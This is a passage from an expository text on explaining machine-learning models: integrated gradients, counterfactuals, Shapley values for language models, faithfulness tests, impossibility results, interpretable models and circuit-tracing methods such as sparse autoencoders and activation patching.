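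Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x* and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

Here *F* is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input, as Shapley values with a fixed baseline do.

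To apply integrated gradients to the essay marker, length (*L*) and rare words (*R*) must be able to take any value from 0 to 1. One formula that fits the four marks is 4 + 2*L* + *R* + 2*LR*. The slope for length is 2 + 2*R*, which rises from 2 to 4 along the line and averages 3. The slope for rare words averages 2. These averages equal the Shapley values, but this depends on the formula. The formula 4 + 2*L* + *R* + 2*L*²*R* gives the four essays the same marks, but integrated gradients then assign 3⅓ points to length and 1⅔ to rare words. The Shapley values are still 3 and 2 because they depend only on the four marks, not on essays in between.

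Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, in which the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

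Integrated gradients is derived from a method that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974 for sharing the cost of a joint project. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only method of its type that meets certain reasonable conditions. Other researchers later found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave four new sets of conditions, each of which does identify the method uniquely.

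A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the right total, and using more points if they don't. With the first essay formula, 20 points give attributions of 3.05 and 2.05.

The choice of baseline affects this method's results too. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image to represent the absence of any object. The formula multiplies by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, so any black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if it is part of a black cat.

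### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest different result

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or change a future one. The EU's highest court has since accepted this kind of explanation. The idea had precedents, including Martens and Provost's search for words whose removal would stop a program from classifying a web page as "adult".

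The method searches for an input *x*′ that is as close as possible to the real input *x* and produces the desired output *y*′. In the formula that Wachter and colleagues use, the program minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *d* is a measure of distance. It repeats the search with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. Their suggested distance adds up the changes in all the input variables, after dividing each change by how much that variable typically differs from its median in the data. This favours explanations that change only a few variables.

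The choice of distance measure can determine what advice a pupil gets. The nine-number network failed an essay with four linking words and four spelling errors, though two more linking words or two fewer errors would have been enough to pass. Suppose pupils' counts of linking words typically differ from the median by four, and their counts of errors by one. Adding two linking words is then a distance of 2/4 = 0.5 and removing two errors is a distance of 2/1 = 2, so the nearest counterfactual has more linking words, and the pupil is advised to add them. If the typical differences were swapped, the advice would be to improve spelling. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, partly because the nearest one may involve something the person cannot change.

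The search can also produce nonsensical results, such as 2.57 spelling errors for this pupil if it used neither scaling nor a restriction to whole numbers. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. Some of the first counterfactuals contained values for race that matched no race in the data. The results made sense after they restricted race to the two values in the data and improved the distance measure. For example, the network would have predicted an average grade for one Black student with an exam score of 28 if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been recorded as white.

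That result is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. An explanation that left out race would not show that the predictions were independent of it. The same network produced the predictions for white students in the data, and their counterfactuals involved only exam scores.

For images, the smallest change that makes a network assign a different label tends to be a tiny alteration to many pixels, which people can barely see. Researchers call these alterations adversarial perturbations and use them to attack classifiers. They are counterfactuals in the mathematical sense, but people learn little from them. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the changed input has to be possible as well as close. Counterfactuals also hold all the other variables constant, even when variables tend to change together. For example, a pupil who writes more will probably also make more spelling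 errors.

### What each method needs and what it asserts

| Method | Access to the model | What it asserts | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs for many altered inputs | Near this input, a simple formula roughly matches the model | What is the model sensitive to here? |
| Shapley values | Outputs for many combinations of parts | Averaged over all orders, each part adds this much to the baseline output | How can the difference from the baseline be shared out? |
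| Integrated gradients | Gradients, which normally require the weights | Along a straight line from the baseline, changes in each variable add this much | The same, for inputs that vary continuously |
| Counterfactual explanation | Outputs; gradients make the search faster | This changed input would have produced the other result | What would have changed the result? |

Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs can compute Shapley values, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part of the input. The two properties of the essay require four runs of the model, and a text with twenty sentences requires 1,048,576, so programs usually sample the combinations. Integrated gradients need far fewer runs, but they do not work for models without usable gradients, such as decision trees. A counterfactual can be hard to find, but anyone who can use the model can check it with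 a single run.

Computing integrated gradients requires access to the inside of a network, but the resulting attributions don't describe what happens there. Any two networks whose outputs always match get the same attributions, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a requirement for any attribution method.

These questions can have different answers even in a very simple case. Suppose an essay passes if it is long or has rare words, and a pupil's essay has both properties. Shapley values, with a short essay with common words as the baseline, give each property half the credit for the pass. Removing only one property wouldn't change the result, so the only counterfactual is to remove both. The smallest set of properties that guarantees a pass is either length alone or rare words alone, and both answers are correct. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares Shapley values with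 such minimal sets and argues that both are valid explanations, contrary to the assumption that each prediction has only one true explanation.

### Applying the methods to language models

Attribution methods divide up a number, so applying them to a chatbot requires a way to turn its text output into one. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) treat sentences or other pieces of the prompt as the parts, use an empty prompt as the baseline, and run the model on different combinations of pieces. In their experiments, they score each combination by how similar its answer is to the answer to the full prompt. A piece with a high Shapley value therefore tends to bring the answer closer to the full-prompt answer, but the value doesn't measure whether the piece made the answer better or worse.

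Random sampling can also stop the attributions from adding up to the total. The Shapley formula uses the output for the same combination several times, sometimes adding it and sometimes subtracting it, and these terms should cancel. If the model gives a different answer each time, they may not. Naudot and colleagues fix this by storing the first answer to each combination and reusing it. The stored answer is still a random draw, so a second calculation from scratch could produce different attributions. To save time, they also tried computing Shapley values only among neighbouring pieces of the prompt, but this too can make the sum wrong. In one of their examples, the attributions add up to 1.25 instead of 2.

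*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. The method is better justified when the model outputs a number. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies it to language models that read financial text and produce a measure of risk, and reports the amount of computation required as a notable limitation. The probability of a model's answer can also serve as the number. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token in a prompt by how much it raises the probability of the response the model gave, compared with leaving that position open to any token. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which a chat window does not show.

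Words also lack an obvious baseline. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes three common ways to replace a missing word: choosing a replacement at random, choosing one that fits the remaining words, or following a causal model of how the words depend on one another. Integrated gradients have a further difficulty, because they follow a line from the baseline to the input between the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and most points on that line don't correspond to any token.

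Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested integrated gradients with a line starting from a list of zeros, and found that it gave far too much influence to the first tokens of a text, obscuring the word "Columbia", which was decisive for the meaning. It concludes that the method performs poorly for large language models because the line passes through inputs unlike those the models were trained on. But *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients more reliable than two simpler gradient methods, both on language models and on models that also process images. Both findings could be right, since the best of three gradient methods may still be poor. Resolving the disagreement would require tests of faithfulness, which have their own difficulties.

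*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using a language model that learns by filling in hidden words anywhere in a text. The marker for a hidden word comes to represent missing information, so it makes a natural baseline. Models that write from left to right, as most chatbots do, have no such marker, so researchers have to improvise a baseline. For a model that takes both text and pictures, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaced the user's words with the token that normally pads short texts, and the picture with a black image.

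Some recent methods are named after Shapley values but use a different kind of evidence. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), TokenShapley compares the final-layer activations for each token of an answer with those for the tokens of the source text, and divides the credit according to how similar they are. It does not remove parts of the source text to see whether the answer changes. A high score therefore shows that the model represents two tokens similarly, but not that the answer depended on the source.

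## When a post-hoc explanation is unfaithful

Post-hoc methods always produce an explanation, whether or not it matches what the model does. Checking the explanation is hard because researchers rarely have a list of the model's true reasons to compare it with. Some tests compare it with human judgment instead. For images, a common test is whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that someone has drawn around the object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that relying on such tests confuses plausibility with faithfulness, since a method can highlight the object perfectly while the model relies on the background. Conversely, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) warns that when an explanation correctly highlights a shortcut the model has learned, users may reject the explanation because they expected something else.

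To test faithfulness without relying on human opinion, researchers can change the input, the model's weights or the training data and check the result.

### Deleting the parts that supposedly mattered

If a model relied on certain words, deleting them should change its output, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues made this pair of tests standard for text in 2020, in a benchmark called ERASER. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a simple version, which takes the *k* highest-ranked parts of a text and computes two scores:

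- Comprehensiveness is 1 if the model's prediction changes when those parts are missing, and 0 otherwise.
- Sufficiency is 1 if the prediction stays the same when only those parts remain, and 0 otherwise.

The final scores are averages over many texts and values of *k*.

The two scores can conflict even for a correct explanation. The program in the earlier example passes an essay if it is long or has rare words. If an essay meets both conditions, the explanation "it passed because it was long" gets 1 for sufficiency, because length alone is enough to pass. It gets 0 for comprehensiveness, because a shorter version would still pass on its rare words.

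A more serious weakness is that deletion produces text unlike anything the model saw in training. If the output changes, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may just handle broken text badly. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with random sets of words of the same size. They measure how much of the model's original score *s* survives when only the chosen words remain:

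retention = (*s*(chosen words) − *s*(empty text)) / (*s*(full text) − *s*(empty text)).

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78, and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If this beats 46 of 50 random choices of words, the explanation has a win rate of 92%. They then test the same explanation with unrelated words filling the gaps. The model gives "gorgeous a seductive an" only 0.61, the retention falls to 0.39, and the win rate falls to 68%.

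Basu and Chakraborty applied this test to seven language models with at most eight billion parameters, on four English datasets, using attention weights and gradients as the explanations. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation did worse than random words, though a few were only a point or two below 50%. Most of the 18 used gradients, which often ranked words such as "a" at the start of a sentence above the words that carried the meaning. The largest conflict between the two versions of the test came from a Llama-3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another. The win rate of its attention weights was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. A result is more trustworthy when both versions agree, as they did at about 77% for a Qwen model on the same task.

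The experiment also found no detectable correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with words that people had marked as important, as one would expect if faithfulness and plausibility are separate properties. However, the experiment did not include LIME or SHAP, and its models are small by current standards.

Better replacements for the missing words don't solve every problem with deletion tests. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes how a model can keep giving the same output for an altered image while relying on a different internal computation from the one that originally produced it. A deletion test that looks only at outputs would miss this change. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still lists as an open question whether such tests capture the right notion of faithfulness, at least for models trained using explanations.

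### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that is now a standard reference. A saliency map is a picture that marks how much each pixel of an image supposedly mattered. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when researchers destroy that learning.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. After each step, it recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. In a second test, it trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until the network had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

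Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and needs no training. A network with random weights would produce almost the same map of a bird as a trained one, so a neat outline of the bird doesn't show that the network recognised it.

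The result for integrated gradients was less clear. The outline of the bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized, even though the signs of the attributions were scrambled and their rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost at once. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the average gradient by the input's difference from the baseline, which keeps features of the image visible in the attributions. A person looking at the picture might not have noticed that the attributions had changed.

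Later work complicates the earlier result for guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. The earlier failure may therefore have been partly due to the photographs, because good and bad maps look much alike when there is only one object to outline. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) does confirm that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights.

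Passing the test proves little. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and then printed random attributions would explain nothing about the network's decisions. It would still pass, because its map would change whenever the weights changed.

### Planting a known reason

Researchers know why a model made a decision if they built the reason into it themselves. The BackX benchmark, from *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), uses backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a classifier to give a chosen label whenever an image contains a certain trigger pattern. An attribution method should then highlight the trigger.

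Explanation methods have done poorly in some recent tests of this kind. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers with a planted shortcut at four different rates. As a classifier comes to depend on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean images falls, and the attributions for real concepts in the images should fall too. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the attributions from one method, PCBM, tended to rise instead, and were largest for the classifier whose accuracy on clean images had collapsed. The correlation between accuracy and attribution was −0.84. On a second dataset it was −0.28, which could be due to chance.

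*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features inside a language model instead of words in its input. The researchers inserted or removed words in 100 pairs of texts and checked whether SHAP picked out the features that the edit had affected. SHAP scored 0.79 for inserted words but only 0.52 for removed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test is itself flawed, because it treats the edit as the known reason for a change in the model's behaviour, and that reason was sometimes weak. The measured behaviour moved in the expected direction in only 77% of removals and 70% of insertions.

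Planted reasons are also simpler than natural ones. A method that finds a trigger pattern may miss a subtle mixture of tone, length and vocabulary, which an essay marker is more likely to have learned. A good result on a model with a planted reason is also only indirect evidence about the model a school has bought.

Since every faithfulness test has weaknesses, some researchers now evaluate the tests themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes editing a language model so that researchers know which of two explanations fits its answer, then checking whether a faithfulness test scores that explanation higher.

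Some recent evidence is more encouraging. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) covers language models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Between 82% and 100% of counterfactuals from post-hoc and hybrid methods changed the decision, compared with 63% to 81% of those the models wrote themselves.

### When methods disagree

Without a trusted test, comparing several explanation methods may not settle the reasons for a prediction, because the methods can disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which input variables ranked highest,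 in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result.

The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top *k* variables that two explanations have in common, and a stricter one also requires each variable to have the same rank. They compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure for the top 11 words. For a network that predicted reoffending from seven variables, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For images, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top regions, but the pixel rankings of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001.

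Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Even with a single method, changing the baseline changed which property of the pupil's essay had the higher Shapley value. But this only helps people who know what each method measures, and the study suggests that many professional users don't.

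*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would remove a sign of unfaithfulness, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful. People can also manipulate attributions to hide what a model relies on.

### What attributions cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Suppose a model gives a pupil's 500-word essay 6 marks, and one of these methods gives length a positive attribution. Using that attribution to predict whether a longer essay would score higher may be no better than guessing.

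It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input variable, every variable gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

There are also two assumptions about the situation. First, the variable can take values in a range around the input, and the baseline includes values in that range but outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, for each behaviour under consideration, the class of possible models includes one that behaves that way within the neighbourhood and follows two straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this for behaviours made of straight pieces.

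Now suppose someone uses only the attributions to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "longer essays score higher" and "longer essays score lower". Specificity is the probability of correctly choosing the first description, in the worst case over all models that fit it. Sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

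No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a sum above 1. Tossing a coin already gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always choosing the first description gives 1 + 0 = 1.

Three essay markers that consider only length illustrate why. With a 100-word essay as the baseline, completeness requires the attribution for length to equal the pupil's mark minus the baseline's mark.

| Program | 100 words (baseline) | 400 words | 500 words (the pupil) | 600 words | Attribution for length |
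|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | −2 |

Programs A and B have the same attribution, but a longer essay gains marks under A and loses them under B. Programs A and C behave identically between 400 and 600 words, but their attributions have opposite signs. The proof generalises these examples to any behaviour near the input and any attribution. One can build a model that has both by changing the function far from the input until its average over the baseline gives the chosen attribution. Linearity extends the construction to many variables, because the model can ignore all but one of them.

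Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside these worst cases, in simple curves and in networks trained on standard datasets. For the curve *ax*² − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution, the attribution at *x* = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time for a range of baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

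Despite the theorem, SHAP still correctly divides up the difference from the baseline, which is all it was designed to do. For a linear model, the attributions do show what happens near the input, and plain gradients reliably show the effect of a small enough change. Above all, anyone who can run the model can answer the question directly by submitting a 600-word essay. The number of runs needed for direct testing rises quickly with the number of variables. In one of their examples, checking ten pixels for a small effect with a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. But for the kind of question a pupil is likely to ask, she would learn more from a few runs than from the Shapley values.

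### The case for not needing explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An interpretable model is one whose design makes its reasons visible, such as a short decision tree or the rule "5 + linking words − 2 × spelling errors". Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, treat her as a leading voice of the view that only models designed to be explained can be explained. The argument has three premises:

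1. In high-stakes decisions, relying on a model that nobody can properly check can do serious harm.
2. Post-hoc explanations of a black box cannot be relied on to be faithful.
3. Interpretable models need not be less accurate than black boxes.

The results above support the second premise, at least as a warning. A stronger version of the premise is that any post-hoc explanation must be false. An explanation that matched the model on every input would amount to the model itself, so anything simpler has to be wrong somewhere.

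This stronger version goes too far. A claim with a stated range and a measured error can be true even though it is incomplete, as "each spelling error costs three marks" was for the first two errors. But explanations often come without either, so a person who receives one can't tell whether it is accurate for her case. A rule that actually computes the mark avoids this problem because it is accurate in every case.

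Madsen and colleagues grant that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability isn't inevitable, but they argue that in practice most companies lack the expertise to build a custom interpretable model, so they choose between a basic one that performs worse and a ready-made neural network. This is a fair description of the market, but it concerns cost and convenience, and an exam board deciding pupils' futures could reasonably be expected to pay more.

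The third premise is weakest for images and text. A single pixel or word means little by itself, so a short rule about pixels or words is unlikely to work well. Designers usually respond by making only part of a network interpretable, but the rest of the network can make that part misleading. In older language networks, for example, a high attention weight on one position didn't necessarily mean that the word there was important, because the weights applied to internal representations that earlier layers had already mixed together. Other networks answer questions by chaining modules with names like "find" and "filter". The chain is easy to read, but each module is a black box that may not do what its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues think neither interpretable design nor post-hoc explanation has had many successes.

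### Many good models, different reasons

Another argument for Rudin's third premise is that if many different models fit the data equally well, one of them may well be simple. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The effect also creates a problem even for faithful explanations.

Suppose every long essay in a school's training data has rare words and every short one has common words. A program that marks only on length would give the same marks to these essays as one that marks only on vocabulary, but a faithful explanation would name length for the first program and vocabulary for the second. The reason a pupil hears would depend on which program the school happened to get. The two programs would also give different marks to a long essay written in common words.

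Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, state as a theorem that a ranking of variables by importance cannot be faithful, stable and complete when two equally good models rely on the same two variables in opposite orders. A faithful ranking has to differ between the models, while a stable one has to be the same for both. Only declaring a tie avoids the conflict, but the ranking is then incomplete because it no longer puts every pair of variables in order. In their example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Income and debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated, and each can come out as the top reason in about half the runs. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their main results concern models that combine many small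 decision trees, so the percentage may not carry over to deep networks.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, so that near-ties appear as ties and reversals fall below 1%. The average is useful for learning about the data, but less useful to an applicant refused by one particular model, because it may not describe that model.

The Rashomon effect also applies to interpretable models. A school could find two simple rules that fit its data equally well, one based on length and one on vocabulary. But the teachers could read both rules and choose the one they were willing to defend.

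### Language models built to be interpretable

Whether Rudin's recommendation can extend to chatbots depends on how much an interpretable design reduces their performance. One established approach is the concept bottleneck, in which a network scores a set of named concepts, then computes its answer from those scores alone. A network that marks essays, for example, might score spelling, structure and argument, and use only those scores to compute the mark. Gao and colleagues explain that these models often lose accuracy because the chosen concepts leave out information the task requires. Hybrid versions add a side channel for the missing information, which improves accuracy but lets part of the answer bypass the named concepts.

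One ambitious recent attempt is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-weight language model from Guide Labs. Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 work on saliency maps, is one of its authors. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, used them to label over a trillion tokens of text, and inserted a concept module between the main network and the final layer. Each output score is then exactly the sum of the known concepts' contributions and a remainder.

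According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of interpretability from the effect of less training. Better evidence comes from experiments that trained models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The module reduced performance slightly, the reduction did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. These are the developer's own figures, and they don't cover models much larger than eight billion weights.

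The exact sum also covers only the last step. It can show that a concept such as "medical advice" raised a word's score, but not how the model detected that concept, which happens in transformer layers that are as hard to interpret as usual. The remainder also has no human labels.

OpenAI's 2025 weight-sparse transformers simplify the computation itself. Training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and researchers have far fewer paths to trace. These models were much smaller than commercial chatbots. Gao and colleagues warn that strong sparsity constraints in general can make training harder and may leave a model less capable and less robust.

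## How a mechanism inside a network is found and tested

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it may have memorised a similar sentence from its training data. Both would produce the same answer, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model to find out which it does, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

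Sharkey and colleagues describe this kind of work as reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. If a proposal fails its test, they have to change either how they divided the network or what they proposed the parts do.

### Finding features

Single neurons are often unsuitable parts, because superposition can spread one feature over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to recover the features from a list of activations *x*. It converts *x* into a longer list *f*, with one number per feature, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

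- *f* = ReLU(W₁*x* + b₁)
- *x̂* = W₂*f* + b₂

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in *f*).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours explanations that use few features. The researcher chooses λ. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and its length must stay at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking *f* and enlarging W₂.

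The earlier example of three colours in two neurons illustrates what the penalty does. Full-strength green produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). With λ = 0.1, some possible explanations of this pair have the following losses:

| Features in use | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red 1, green 2, blue 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Neuron 1 negative" 0.5, "neuron 2 positive" 0.87 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
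| Green 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Green 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

Three of the explanations rebuild the activations perfectly, so reconstruction error alone can't distinguish them. The penalty is lower for the single green feature than for a mixture of three colours or a description in terms of neurons. The same is true for blue, while for red the colour and neuron descriptions have equal penalties. Over many examples, the penalty therefore pushes training towards the colour directions, even though nobody specified them in advance.

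The last row has the lowest loss, so the penalty also makes the feature's activation slightly too low. A larger λ increases this error, and at λ = 2 the lowest-loss solution uses no features. Researchers therefore have to balance the simplicity of the description against its accuracy.

Training produces feature directions but does not label them. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. This method is error-prone. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* many labelling mistakes even for features involved in simple arithmetic, where they could check each label against every possible input.

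### Connecting the features

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how the network computes the next activations from them. A transcoder comes closer to describing that computation because it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, using a wide layer of features of which only a few are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* trained transcoders on three language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

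Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the network's running total at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of the MLP block there and in every later layer. Its loss again has two terms:

Σ ‖*ŷ*(*ℓ*) − *y*(*ℓ*)‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* × ‖W‖ × *a*).

Here *y*(*ℓ*) is the real output of the MLP block in layer *ℓ* and *ŷ*(*ℓ*) is the prediction. In the penalty, *a* is a feature's activation, ‖W‖ is the combined size of the weights through which the feature contributes to the predictions, and *c* is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty comes closer to counting the active features.

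Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, which does its work with features instead of neurons. It is only an approximation. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active for each token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 22%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in half of the test cases. (The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence.)

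To study one prompt, researchers correct the replacement model for that prompt. They run the original model, measure the transcoder's error at each point, and add it back as an "error node". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions in the text, and the factors that rescale its activations, and hold both fixed. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes guarantee the match.

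The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Its edges are attributions between these nodes, so they cover the steps in between as well as the input. With the attention patterns fixed, the total input to a feature is a plain sum, and the contribution of node *s* to feature *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*),

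the activation of *s* multiplied by the strength of the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for saying a capital, and 0.8 from an error node. Its total input is 4, and a fifth of that has no explanation, since nothing in the graph leads into an error node.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges that influence the output least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then group related features by hand, because the features can be narrower than the concepts a researcher has in mind. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

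Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph can't show why the model moved information from one place to another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on text following "(B)", but did not show how the model had picked out 1945.

### Activation patching

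An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only a hypothesis about the original. Testing the hypothesis requires an intervention on the original model. A common one is activation patching:

1. Run the model on one prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on a second prompt that differs in one respect.
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored value from the first.
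4. Measure how far the output moves towards the first prompt's output.

If *m* is the measure of the output, then

share restored = (*m*(patched) − *m*(second)) / (*m*(first) − *m*(second)).

For example, let *m* be the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". Suppose *m* is 4 for the prompt about Dallas and −6 for the same prompt about Oakland, which is in California. If copying one activation from the Dallas run into the Oakland run raises *m* from −6 to −1, it restores half of the 10-point difference. Copying an activation that raises *m* only to −5.5 restores 5%.

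The choice of prompts limits which activations the test can detect. Both of these prompts ask for a capital, so an activation that represents only "capital" would be the same in both runs, and copying it would change nothing. Detecting it would require a different pair, such as one prompt asking for the state's capital and another asking for its governor.

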